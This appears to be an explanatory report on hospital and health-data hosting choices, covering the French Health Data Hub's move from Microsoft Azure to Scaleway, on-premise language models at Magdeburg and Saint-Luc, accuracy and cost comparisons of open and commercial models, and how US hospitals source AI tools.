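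The CNIL did approve smaller uses. Its *Délibération 2023-146 du 21 décembre 2023* (2024) authorised the hub to build a database called EMC2 on Azure for a project with the European Medicines Agency. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, an MP described the decision as reluctant but legally sound, because a new EU–US agreement on data transfers was in force. The three-year authorisation is due to expire around the end of 2026, when the hub will probably still be using Azure.

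### Why servers in France do not settle the matter

American law reaches the data through the company that controls them. In a criminal case, the process under the CLOUD Act would run roughly as follows:

1. A US prosecutor convinces a judge that a customer's files probably contain evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant to Microsoft.
2. Microsoft has to search everything it controls, including files that a subsidiary stores in Europe.
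3. Microsoft can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The Act's special procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. In other cases Microsoft has to rely on general arguments about respect for foreign law.
4. If the court upholds the warrant, Microsoft has to hand over whatever it can. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not accept a foreign court order by itself as grounds for doing so, and normally requires a treaty. Microsoft may therefore have to break one law to obey the other.

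Microsoft spent years fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. It won on appeal in 2016, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

Intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has let them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. These powers were a main reason the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield.

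EU rules on data transfers would not exempt Microsoft from American orders, which it would be subject to even if the hub kept every record in Paris and so transferred nothing. The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU if the European Commission finds that the other country protects them adequately, or if the sender adds safeguards such as standard contract terms. The Commission made such a finding for certified American companies in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, rejecting a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French MP.

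In June 2025 a Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He also said Microsoft contests unfounded demands and has promised its customers to do so. The news site ActuIA's headline said Microsoft France could not oppose US demands for data, which is true only of valid demands.

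The chance that an American prosecutor would want French insurance claims is small. Laurent Vilbœuf, then the hub's interim director, told an inquiry chaired by Latombe in March 2026 that the Conseil d'État considered the risk very low, though not zero (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026). The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, was more worried about the value of such a large dataset to companies training AI. The CLOUD Act is poorly suited to obtaining data for AI training, since a warrant has to concern a particular crime.

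Vilbœuf also warned of a "kill switch". If Microsoft stopped sending updates, the hub would lose security updates first. This risk had become less theoretical in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court.

### What encryption protects

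Vilbœuf listed the hub's safeguards on Azure, and each one stops a different kind of access.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing each patient's identity with a code, twice over | Anyone reading a name in the data | Recognising someone from dates and treatments that the reader already knows |
| Encrypting stored data and data in transit | Reading a stolen disk or an intercepted message | Reading by anyone who holds the key, including the host if it manages the keys |
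| Keeping the keys on equipment that only the customer controls | The host decrypting stored files to answer an order | Reading data while a program is using them |
| Refusing access to Microsoft's engineers | Staff seeing data during maintenance | Access by other means if the host is forced to cooperate |

The third row describes an option that customers can add, and Vilbœuf did not say whether the hub uses it. When Chatelain asked him whether the data stay encrypted during processing, he could not answer and offered to reply in writing.

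Whether the host can access records during processing is the most important question for AI, because a program can't calculate with ordinary encrypted values and has to decrypt them first. The customer may own the key and be able to withdraw it, but during a training run, which can last for days, both the key and the readable records are on a machine the host runs.

Two techniques narrow this gap. Confidential computing decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor, which the host's own software can't read. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker, usually also an American company, and a flaw in the design could expose the data. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for training large models.

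No form of encryption protects a hospital from losing access to its data when a service is shut off. Even if the hospital fully controls its keys, it needs a copy of the data elsewhere.

### The case for a large cloud

A French host removes the risk of an American demand for the hub's data, but could add other risks if its security is worse than Microsoft's. Criminals often attack French hospitals, whereas nobody has documented such a demand. Vilbœuf said that security and sovereignty overlap but are not the same.

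The hub protects each weak point with up to three defences, which rely on advanced cloud services that French companies were slow to offer. A government study at the end of 2023 found that no French commercial cloud it examined met more than 51% of the requirements for EMC2. Building an equivalent cloud inside government would also have been hard. The finance ministry's own cloud, Nubo, cost €55.8 million over nine years, while OVHcloud, the largest French provider, invested about €350 million in 2024 alone, and the big American companies spend many times more than that.

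French companies dispute that the comparisons were fair. Latombe said that the French candidates for EMC2 were not asked exactly the same questions as the American ones. He also pointed out that a study had found no sovereign host capable only about a year and a half before the hub decided to switch to one. Hela Ghariani, who became the hub's director in April 2026, attributed the change to improvements by French and European providers. She told the inquiry that they had since added better control of users' access, better management of encryption keys, and a managed version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2026).

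Both explanations may be partly right. A buyer that writes its requirements around the service it already uses will tend to find that no other service meets them.

Another option is to run American software under French control. S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, operates Google's cloud technology in France and passed the state's strictest security test in December 2025. The arrangement shields the data from American orders while keeping many of Google's tools. Chatelain objected that the service could still be cut off, because S3NS depends on Google for the technology.

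England accepted an American supplier in November 2023, when NHS England gave a group led by Palantir a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million for the Federated Data Platform, which joins up hospitals' data to help run the health service.

### SecNumCloud and the move to Scaleway

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, grants to individual cloud services for three years at a time. Independent auditors check close to 300 requirements, covering areas such as encryption, physical security and staff access. The current version also requires protection from non-European law. It caps non-European ownership of a provider at 24% for a single owner and 39% in total, so Microsoft can't qualify directly.

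Since 2021, government policy had required qualified hosts for especially sensitive state data in commercial clouds, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. A 2024 law known as SREN made this a legal duty, but the government took two years to issue the implementing decree, according to Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform*. A prime minister's order in August 2026 then made the current version of the SecNumCloud security standard, 3.2, compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds, Boero (2026) reports in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*.

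The hub first planned to put an interim copy of the SNDS in an Oracle database with a sovereign host. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* gave summer 2026 as the target. The hub cancelled the tender for the interim copy after working out that it would not be ready until May 2027 and that moving the whole platform would take about as long.

On 9 February 2026 the hub published its needs through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. Eight providers made offers, and the hub questioned them for more than 28 hours. None met all of its 350 or more technical requirements. On 23 April the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad. Experts from the national computing research institute Inria, the state's digital directorate and the health ministry helped with the choice.

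Scaleway, the French company the hub chose, did not have the SecNumCloud qualification, which is meant to prove that only French law applies to a host. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French health data hub* reports that the company had shown a credible plan for getting it and that a rival service from Orange already had it. In late October 2026, Scaleway's website still described the qualification as "not yet granted". Latombe had told Ghariani that the SREN law obliges the hub to use a qualified host.

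The hub expects to have its own copy of the main SNDS database on Scaleway between the end of 2026 and early 2027. It first needs a security audit, including a simulated attack, and a new authorisation from the CNIL. The Plateforme des données de santé's product roadmap, *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (May 2026), still listed the migration as under analysis or development.

Azure will remain in use after that point. In its annual report, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) described a gradual exit during 2026, but Ghariani told MPs that the hub would keep Azure running for 12 to 18 months because more than 250 projects use it and can't simply stop.

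### What the move costs

Azure cost about €10.5 million before tax from 2019 to February 2026, or roughly €1.7 million a year. Consultants, mainly from Capgemini, cost about €10 million more.

The announcement of Scaleway did not include a price. Ghariani said that Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest and that she expected no substantial price difference from Azure over time. She promised MPs the detailed figures only in writing. The hub's developers will do most of the work, joined by two Scaleway experts.

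The main extra cost is paying for two platforms at once. At the average rate so far, another 12 to 18 months of Azure would cost €1.7 million to €2.5 million, or less if its use falls as projects move. Buying through UGAP also adds fees, which Latombe put at about 30%, citing a Senate estimate. Vilbœuf defended the expense on the grounds of speed and a wider choice.

Qualified hosting usually costs 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary service, although Scaleway says it will charge no premium. On a bill the size of the hub's Azure bill, the premium would be €400,000 to €700,000 a year. The hub spends about €13 million a year on staff, so the price of sovereign hosting was never a strong reason to stay with Microsoft. But the hub's budget is tight, as its main grant from the health insurer fell from €29.6 million in 2024 to €12.6 million in 2026, slightly less than the payroll.

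### What the delay cost research

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale in 2025 that the hub did not hold the SNDS data because it had no ultra-secure host. The insurer therefore remained the bottleneck, and in 2024 it carried out more than 300 separate extractions for research projects, a task the hub was supposed to take over.

Researchers waited about 18 months on average to receive their data after submitting a project. The wait was six to 11 months in Finland, and in 2022 it was less than four months at UK Biobank, a large British research database. Requests from private companies for SNDS data fell from about 100 a year in 2018–2020 to 54 in 2022, then recovered.

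The hub reports that the wait dropped to four months in 2024, not counting the CNIL's review, which took 65 days on average. The hub had lent the insurer some staff to help prepare data, and a new agreement let the hub sign contracts with researchers directly. Neither change required a new host, so some of the delay came from understaffing and unclear responsibilities, which the hub and the insurer could have addressed years earlier.

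Chatelain also cited an estimate by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, that the hub had returned €500,000 against an expected €54 million. Vilbœuf disputed the figure and said nobody can easily put a value on treatments avoided or lives saved because of a study. He counted about 30 finished projects that had already produced advances.

### Who may inspect, and who holds the logs

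On Azure, the hub can analyse activity logs, which record who opened which data. But Microsoft's own systems produce these logs, so the hub has to trust Microsoft for their accuracy, and a secret order might require an American company to provide data without the access appearing in the customer's logs. When Chatelain asked whether the hub's contract let its staff read the platform's source code and updates, Vilbœuf did not know.

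A SecNumCloud host has to record what its administrators do, and outside auditors check that it does. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that Google has also given S3NS, a French company, access to its source code, which helps S3NS audit every layer of the software and hardware. Most hospitals can't get this access from a vendor, but S3NS got it because it would otherwise have had no product to sell to the state.

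These inspections cover the computers and the people who run them, but don't test whether a model trained there predicts correctly. The hub's own design helps more with that than the host's nationality does, because the training data stay in a workspace that the hub controls. An authorised auditor could go back to the records a model learned from, if the hub has kept them. Scaleway's terms leave customers responsible for access and encryption under either arrangement.

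Outsiders can't inspect how the host was chosen either, so a hospital that wants to learn from the comparison can see only the result. Ghariani said that trade secrecy covered parts of the eight offers and that she would answer detailed questions about them in writing.

Sovereignty can also limit who receives the data. A new EU regulation, the European Health Data Space, will let researchers apply for health data across borders. France wanted the regulation to require hosts immune to foreign law, but secured only a rule that the data stay in the EU, with exceptions for some countries whose privacy law the Commission accepts. Ghariani expects France to refuse to share data with countries that have weaker hosting rules, and those countries to challenge the refusals in court.

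French hospitals face looser rules than the hub. Ordinary health hosting requires only the certificate that Azure already had in 2019. In April 2026, 302 providers held that certificate, while about nine had SecNumCloud. A decree of March 2026 limits where hosts may store health data, according to *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a note by the legal department of AP-HP, the Paris public hospital system. Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*, reports that in November 2026 the Cour des comptes criticised the state for putting €75 million into hospitals' research databases without always requiring the highest level of sovereignty.

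Certified hosts must now declare in their contracts whether foreign laws apply to them, and the state's digital health agency is to publish these declarations. A hospital will be able to look up its own host, or the host of an AI product it is about to buy.

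## Magdeburg University Hospital: running an open-weight language model on site

The Health Data Hub is changing hosts partly to keep its data out of reach of American law. A hospital can also avoid using an outside host by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The university hospital in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, has offered its staff such a system since 3 March 2025. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026) describe how it works and what its users think of it in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*.

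### The platform and its users

The hospital's data team built the platform from open-source software and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, a Meta model with about 90 billion parameters that accepts text and images. The platform runs on one server with a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model generates 25.3 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 19 English words, which is faster than most people read.

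About 5,500 people worked at the hospital and its medical faculty in May 2025. The team aimed the platform at 1,484 of them, in administration, health care and research, and 322 registered. Two months after the launch, the team sent them a survey and received 91 complete responses.

| Survey result | Respondents (of 91) |
|---|---|
| Extremely or moderately satisfied with speed and reliability | 64 (70%) |
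| Extremely or moderately satisfied with the quality of answers | 55 (60%) |
| Saved at least 30 minutes of work a week | 40 (44%) |
| Criticised the quality of answers | 34 (37%) |
| Complained of false answers, such as invented references | 12 (13%) |

As Grünig and colleagues acknowledge, the people who answered were probably more enthusiastic than the 231 who did not. The survey measured satisfaction, not accuracy. A user can expose an invented reference by looking it up, but a wrong detail in a summary of a long record is harder to notice, so the 12 complaints are a poor measure of how often the model was wrong. The error rate matters because health care staff reported using the platform for decision support as well as for letters and translations.

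### What the licence permits

Magdeburg's choice of model raises a legal question unrelated to patient data. The hospital is in Germany, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B is a multimodal model, meaning it handles images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of Meta's own licence for Llama, withholds the right to use the multimodal models from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there.

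The limit has exceptions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company outside the EU can build a product on such a model and sell it to EU customers, but this does not cover a hospital that downloads the model and builds its own platform. Meta also invites academic institutions and government agencies to request permission case by case, and a public university hospital might argue that the limit does not apply to it because it is neither an individual nor a company. Magdeburg may have had permission, but Grünig and colleagues call the model open source and do not discuss the limit. Another EU hospital that wants to copy the system should ask Meta first.

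A text-only model avoids the problem. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn asked whether the limit applied to Llama 3.3 70B, and a member of Meta's Llama team replied that the model is text only. Magdeburg would have lost little by choosing a text-only model, because Llama 3.2 officially supports German for text but only English when a question includes an image, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3.2-90b-vision-instruct*, which reproduces the model's documentation.

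Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also sets terms that apply to every hospital, inside the EU or not. Meta provides the model "as is", without a warranty, and the user alone is responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. If the user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The use policy forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, but Meta says organisations registered as critical infrastructure under German law may still use it for other purposes. Germany's largest hospitals are on that register, so their lawyers would have to decide which clinical uses count as operating the hospital.

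Licences differ between open-weight models. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such limit on EU users.

### What it costs

Grünig and colleagues estimate that a million tokens from their server cost €150 ($162), about ten times what a commercial service charges for output. They assume the server is used for two years, 12 hours a day on working days. At 25.3 tokens a second, it would produce about 546 million tokens, which implies a total cost of about $88,500 for the server and its power.

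Electricity is a small part of that. The server draws about 1,475 watts when working and 907 watts when idle. If nobody turns it off at night, it uses about 19,300 kilowatt-hours in two years, more than half of it while idle. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour this costs $2,900, and a German hospital may well pay more.

Grünig and colleagues leave out maintenance, upgrades and security patches. The table adds half an engineer's time, assuming a full-time post costs $100,000 a year. For the commercial service, it uses the prices that Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) paid OpenAI for GPT-5.3 Chat, as reported in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*. It assumes that users of that service send three tokens for each one they receive.

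| Cost over two years | On site | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $85,600 | none |
| Electricity | $2,900 | none |
| Half an engineer | $100,000 | none |
| 546 million output tokens at $14 per million | none | $7,650 |
| 1,640 million input tokens at $1.75 per million | none | $2,870 |
| Total | $188,500 | $10,520 |

The staff figure is a guess, and a hospital that buys a commercial service also needs someone to connect it, manage the contract and help users. But even without staff costs, the server and its electricity cost more than eight times as much as the commercial tokens.

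The real gap is probably wider, because the estimate assumes that the server runs without pause during those 12 hours. To keep it that busy, each of the 322 users would have to generate about 2,500 words every working day. If each user instead asked for five 500-token answers a week, all 322 together would generate about 80 million tokens in two years. The server would then cost about $1,100 per million tokens, while the commercial service would charge about $1,550 for all 80 million.

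#### Batching

The figure of 25.3 tokens a second appears to be for a single answer. A graphics processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each fetch for several requests. Serving software therefore groups requests into batches, which may slow each answer a little but greatly increases total output.

In *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026), one graphics processor ran a compressed model of about 70 billion parameters for 24 hours, handling ten requests at a time. It generated each answer at 11 to 15 tokens a second, for a combined 109 tokens a second. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a server with eight H100s, handling requests one at a time rather than together cut output 11-fold and raised the energy used per token 6.6-fold on average. In *Where Does the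 Energy Go?* (2026), output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second as requests became more frequent, while the machine's power rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts.

The next table keeps Magdeburg's two-year cost at $88,500, excluding staff, and changes only the total speed. The speeds come from different models and hardware, so the results are rough.

| Total output per second | Where the speed comes from | Cost per million tokens |
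|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | Magdeburg | $162 |
| 109 tokens | Ten requests at once on one L20 | $38 |
| 190 tokens | Estimate for Llama 3.3 70B on one A100, an older NVIDIA processor | $22 |
| 278 tokens | Magdeburg's speed multiplied by 11 | $15 |

In the last row, the server nearly matches the commercial output price of $14. But that price depends on people using the extra tokens, and 322 users would each have to generate about 28,000 words per working day to use them all. At Magdeburg, the main benefit of batching would be shorter queues when many people use the platform at once. To cut the cost per token, the hospital would need far more users, or large jobs such as extracting facts from years of records overnight.

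This explains why other estimates are much more favourable to local models. The speed of 190 tokens comes from *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025), which calculates that Llama 3.3 70B on a $15,000 A100 pays for itself in about 18 months compared with GPT-5. The calculation assumes that an organisation uses all 120 million tokens the processor can produce in a month, and it leaves out staff, maintenance and the rest of the server. Magdeburg's server could produce at most 23 million a month at its reported speed, and at that volume the $15,000 would take about eight years to recover.

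An expensive platform can still be worth having. If the survey respondents are typical, about 140 of the 322 users save at least half an hour a week, or some 3,500 hours a year in total. Even with the engineer, the hospital would pay about $27 per hour saved. But users estimated these savings themselves, and a commercial service would probably save them as much time. The higher price gives the hospital control over the model and the data, a trade-off that Grünig and colleagues think institutions may accept for sensitive records.

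### What local control adds to an audit

Nobody else can change a model the hospital has downloaded, and the hospital can use a digital fingerprint of the file to prove that the model it tested in March is the one it used in October. A vendor can offer something similar by keeping dated versions available, but the vendor decides for how long. In January 2026, Bigan and Dufour could still use an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (2026).

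The hospital can also record every prompt and answer, with the user, time and model version, and keep these records for as long as its own rules allow. Auditors can therefore study what staff asked, which a vendor's customers can do only if the product saves the prompts. They can also repeat a test as often as they like at almost no cost, and can use real patient records because no data leaves the building. Meta says it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model.

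Repeating a test can produce different wording. Models normally choose at random among likely next tokens, so the auditor has to turn random sampling off. Even then, tiny rounding differences between batches can occasionally change an answer.

The auditor should also record how the hospital runs the model. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B has 88.8 billion parameters, which do not fit in 80 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each. Magdeburg must have used a copy compressed to less than one byte per parameter or kept part of the model in the server's slower main memory. Compression can change a model's answers slightly, so Meta's published test results may not apply exactly to a compressed copy.

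The parameters do not show what data the model was trained on. The model documentation reproduced by NVIDIA lists 6 billion pairs of images and text, with a cutoff of December 2023, and gives the collection method as "Unknown". An auditor cannot find out how much of the material was medical, which languages it was in, or whether it included the test questions used to compare models. The parameters also don't help much with finding faults, at least in the small clinical networks where Liu and Yang compared audits with and without them.

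Magdeburg also has no vendor to call when an answer is wrong. Meta tells developers in its documentation to run safety tests for their own use of the model, so the hospital alone has a duty that it would otherwise share with a vendor. The survey is the only published evidence from Magdeburg so far.

### A larger system in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has done more of this work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on the hospital's own server and opens inside Epic's record software. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters.

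When a doctor asks about a patient, the software collects up to 20 documents from the record and adds them to the question. The answer lists its sources, and the doctor can open the external ones without leaving the record. The system passes on only what that doctor already has permission to see. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it.

The server has eight NVIDIA H200 processors and cost $400,000, but the hospital also uses it for research, clinical coding and training other models. It can process up to 50 requests at once. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware costing less than $50,000 would be enough for a hospital that only wants to run a smaller model.

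Saint-Luc tests each new model on a set of medical exam questions and on its own standard tasks. A group of doctors then tries it in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their reports. The hospital records which version produced each answer. It also notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant is an in-house medical device. EU law lets a hospital make and use such a device without a CE mark, but the hospital takes on some of the manufacturer's duties, since it must meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management.

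The evidence on accuracy is still thin. Griot and colleagues aimed to study adoption, not clinical benefit. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, users rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably. Doctors most often complained that the assistant had left something out, such as a patient's tumour marker results. They reported only one invention, a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but not yet in the record. Doctors gave less feedback once the system became routine, so the hospital can't count on users to report errors.

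Saint-Luc also still relies on large vendors. Epic controls the software in which the assistant opens, and the index of the hospital's procedures and guidelines, which contains no patient data, runs on Microsoft's Azure.

### Open-weight models against commercial ones

Running a model locally gives the hospital control over it, but patients may be worse off if it gives worse answers than a commercial model. Four studies published in 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison on medical tasks.

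Weng and colleagues, at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, asked models to recognise when a radiology report mentions a finding only to rule it out, as in "no evidence of dissection". In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* (Lanter, Masel and colleagues, 2026), four surgeons at Balgrist University Hospital in Zurich rated answers to 20 invented patient questions following orthopaedic surgery, without knowing which model wrote each answer. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (2026), Fink, Bischoff and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital had models extract 14 facts from each of 2,923 reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* counted the summaries that contained unsupported facts at two American medical centres.

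| Study and measure | Commercial | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues: F1 | GPT-5.3 Chat 0.974 | Gemma 4 0.957 |
| Lanter and colleagues: surgeons' rating, out of 1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.949, GPT-5 0.937 | GPT-OSS 0.873, Apertus 0.693 |
| Fink and colleagues: reports with all 14 facts right | 89.8% (average of 4 models) | 84.1% (average of 18 models) |
| *A real-world feasibility evaluation*: summaries with an unsupported fact | Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.2% | Qwen3-8B 21.7% |

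The commercial models did better in three of the four, though the difference in Heidelberg was not statistically significant. Which open-weight model a hospital chooses matters at least as much as whether it chooses a commercial one. In Zurich, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable model, came fairly close to GPT-5. Apertus, from a Swiss public research initiative, was far behind and the most dangerous of the four models, and the surgeons found harmful content in nine of its 20 answers. A hospital that chose only for openness would still have picked Apertus, which is the easiest of the four models to audit because its makers published its training code and a way to reconstruct its training data.

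The Taiwanese result may favour GPT-5.3 Chat, because the researchers used that model to refine their instructions. Adjusting the instructions for the other models made no consistent difference in a small test. Most of Gemma's extra misses were in shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis". Gemma recognised 81.5% of such phrases, compared with 97.2% for GPT-5.3 Chat, so a hospital using Gemma to filter alerts would get more false alarms from radiologists who write that way.

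Much smaller models, which Weng and colleagues trained on 4,200 reports labelled by an expert, beat them both. The best versions reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985. One of these processed all 1,200 test reports for a cent, compared with $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat. The labels took an estimated 63 to 126 hours of expert work, but a hospital can run such a model on an ordinary graphics card.

In Heidelberg, a simple set of written rules got 91.3% of reports completely right, more than the average open-weight or commercial language model. When the rules handled the easy fields and a language model handled only the difficult ones, the open-weight models reached 98.4% and the commercial ones 98.9%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted the rules' answers as correct wherever the rules had not flagged a problem. The comparison between the two kinds of model is more reliable,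 and suggests a well-designed workflow can remove most of the difference.

*A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar overall view on extracting information from medical text. It finds commercial models better at complex reasoning and at keeping to a required format, and open models easier to audit, adapt and keep inside the hospital.

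Magdeburg's model is now weak even among open-weight ones. It scored 46.7% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Pan and colleagues list 78.2% for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and 85.4% for GPT-5, though the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI designed its open-weight model to run on a single H100, so Magdeburg could probably close most of the gap with GPT-5 without buying anything, though it would have to validate the new model.

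### When a vendor changes or withdraws a model

A vendor's update to a hosted model can make a hospital's own test results out of date. If the hospital found that the model omits a medication in 1% of the discharge letters it drafts, the next version's rate may differ. If the vendor retires the model, the hospital has to validate a replacement, though Google gave users of its text classifiers nine months to find one.

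Customers of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had no such notice in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so customers could not judge how long it might last.

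The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

A hospital in Boston would have lost access to Fable 5 just as one in Berlin did. Each could have gone back to writing by hand or switched to a model it had not tested for the task. Storing patient data in Europe would not have helped, because the order concerned access to the model. Losing access is a different risk from the one in the French dispute over Microsoft, which was mostly about who could read the data.

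Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way, but open-weight models also disappear from the market. Llama 3.1 70B is no longer available through Meta's download page, which points users to Llama 3.3, and the hosting company Roboflow lists Magdeburg's model as no longer available to run there (Roboflow's *Llama 3.2 Vision 90b*). A hospital with its own copy can keep using it if it follows the licence and has working hardware. However, the model's knowledge still ends in December 2023, so its answers will not reflect later drug warnings or guidelines unless the hospital supplies the text with the question.

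Hospitals that rent a model can prepare for losing it by keeping a set of real cases with the correct answers and a second model that has already passed a test on them. Labeling the cases takes most of the time. Weng and colleagues' second annotator needed three hours to label 100 reports, so 1,200 would take about 36 hours. Running all 1,200 through a commercial model took 35 minutes and cost $21.80. A hospital with such a set could test a replacement on the day it lost the original, but would still need time to check how clinicians work with the new one.

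## How hospitals choose between commercial and open systems

Magdeburg and Saint-Luc run downloaded models on their own servers. Most hospitals buy AI instead, and they usually look first at the company that supplies their record software.

### Where hospitals get their AI

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of American hospitals' information technology. In 2023, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2023 and 2024 surveys. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey. The table shows where hospitals that used each kind of AI got it. Many hospitals used more than one source.

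| Kind of AI and year | EHR vendor | Another company | Built by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, 2023 | 79% | 59% | 54% |
| Predictive, 2024 | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Predictive, 2025 | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative, 2025 | 61% | 85% | 29% |

The 2025 jump in predictive models from other companies may have occurred partly because the questions also began to cover tools that run outside the record software.

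The share of hospitals with a generative AI tool connected to their record software rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Counting separate tools as well, the 2025 figure was 77%, mostly because of AI scribes.

Hospitals tend to use the EHR vendor's AI tools for work that staff do inside the record. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied only on the EHR vendor's tool, and 67% did so for discharge summaries. For interpreting medical images, 73% relied only on other sources.

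These surveys provide little information about open systems. Hospitals could answer that a model came from the "public domain", but neither team's breakdown includes that answer. The figures for hospital-built models are a poor substitute, because Richwine and colleagues think most of these are probably commercial models that staff have adapted, for instance by writing their own instructions.

### Why the record vendor usually wins

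A sepsis score needs every patient's latest vital signs, test results and orders, which the EHR vendor's software already holds. Another company has to get that data out of the software and then put its alert where nurses will see it. Richwine and colleagues suggest that this explains why outside companies do better in generative AI. A scribe, for example, needs a recording more than it needs a patient's laboratory history.

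Hospitals have other good reasons to stay with the vendor they know. According to Wachter, in *Damn it, they’re good*, they trust Epic and are confident it will still be in business in five years, which no start-up can guarantee. Epic also sells some of its AI tools as a bundle at a single price, undercutting companies that sell one tool. Buying from Epic spares IT staff from assessing dozens of sales pitches. One administrator told Wachter that their health system would choose a B-grade tool from Epic over an A-minus tool from a rival.

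Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, advises three companies that may compete with Epic. He thinks specialist companies' tools may well be better, but acknowledges that comparable data on them are hard to find. A hospital that chooses its EHR vendor's tool therefore often can't tell how much accuracy it is giving up, if any.

Hospitals that buy AI from another company also risk their EHR vendor copying the product. Epic at first left note-writing to Microsoft and the start-up Abridge, but released its own scribe in February 2026 (Axios, *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI*, 2026). In November, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) described health systems dropping AI tools that patients had ignored or that Epic had made redundant. In a survey for Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), 74% of respondents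 named dependence on their EHR vendor as a top barrier to putting AI to work. Qventus sells AI to hospitals, so it has an interest in that finding.

Some hospitals build their own tools. Michael Hasselberg of Nebraska Medicine told Axios that this has never been easier for a health system with its own data scientists and engineers. But hospitals then have to maintain what they build. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer found maintenance costs for clinical AI far higher than expected, and Mayo has more specialists than most hospitals that might build their own tools.

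### Which hospitals test

In the 2023 survey, 44% of hospitals using predictive models tested all or most of them for bias, and another 29% tested some or a few. People often cite the 44% as the share that did any bias testing, but that share was nearly three-quarters. By 2024, the share testing all or most of their models had risen from 44% to 57% for bias and from 63% to 71% for accuracy.

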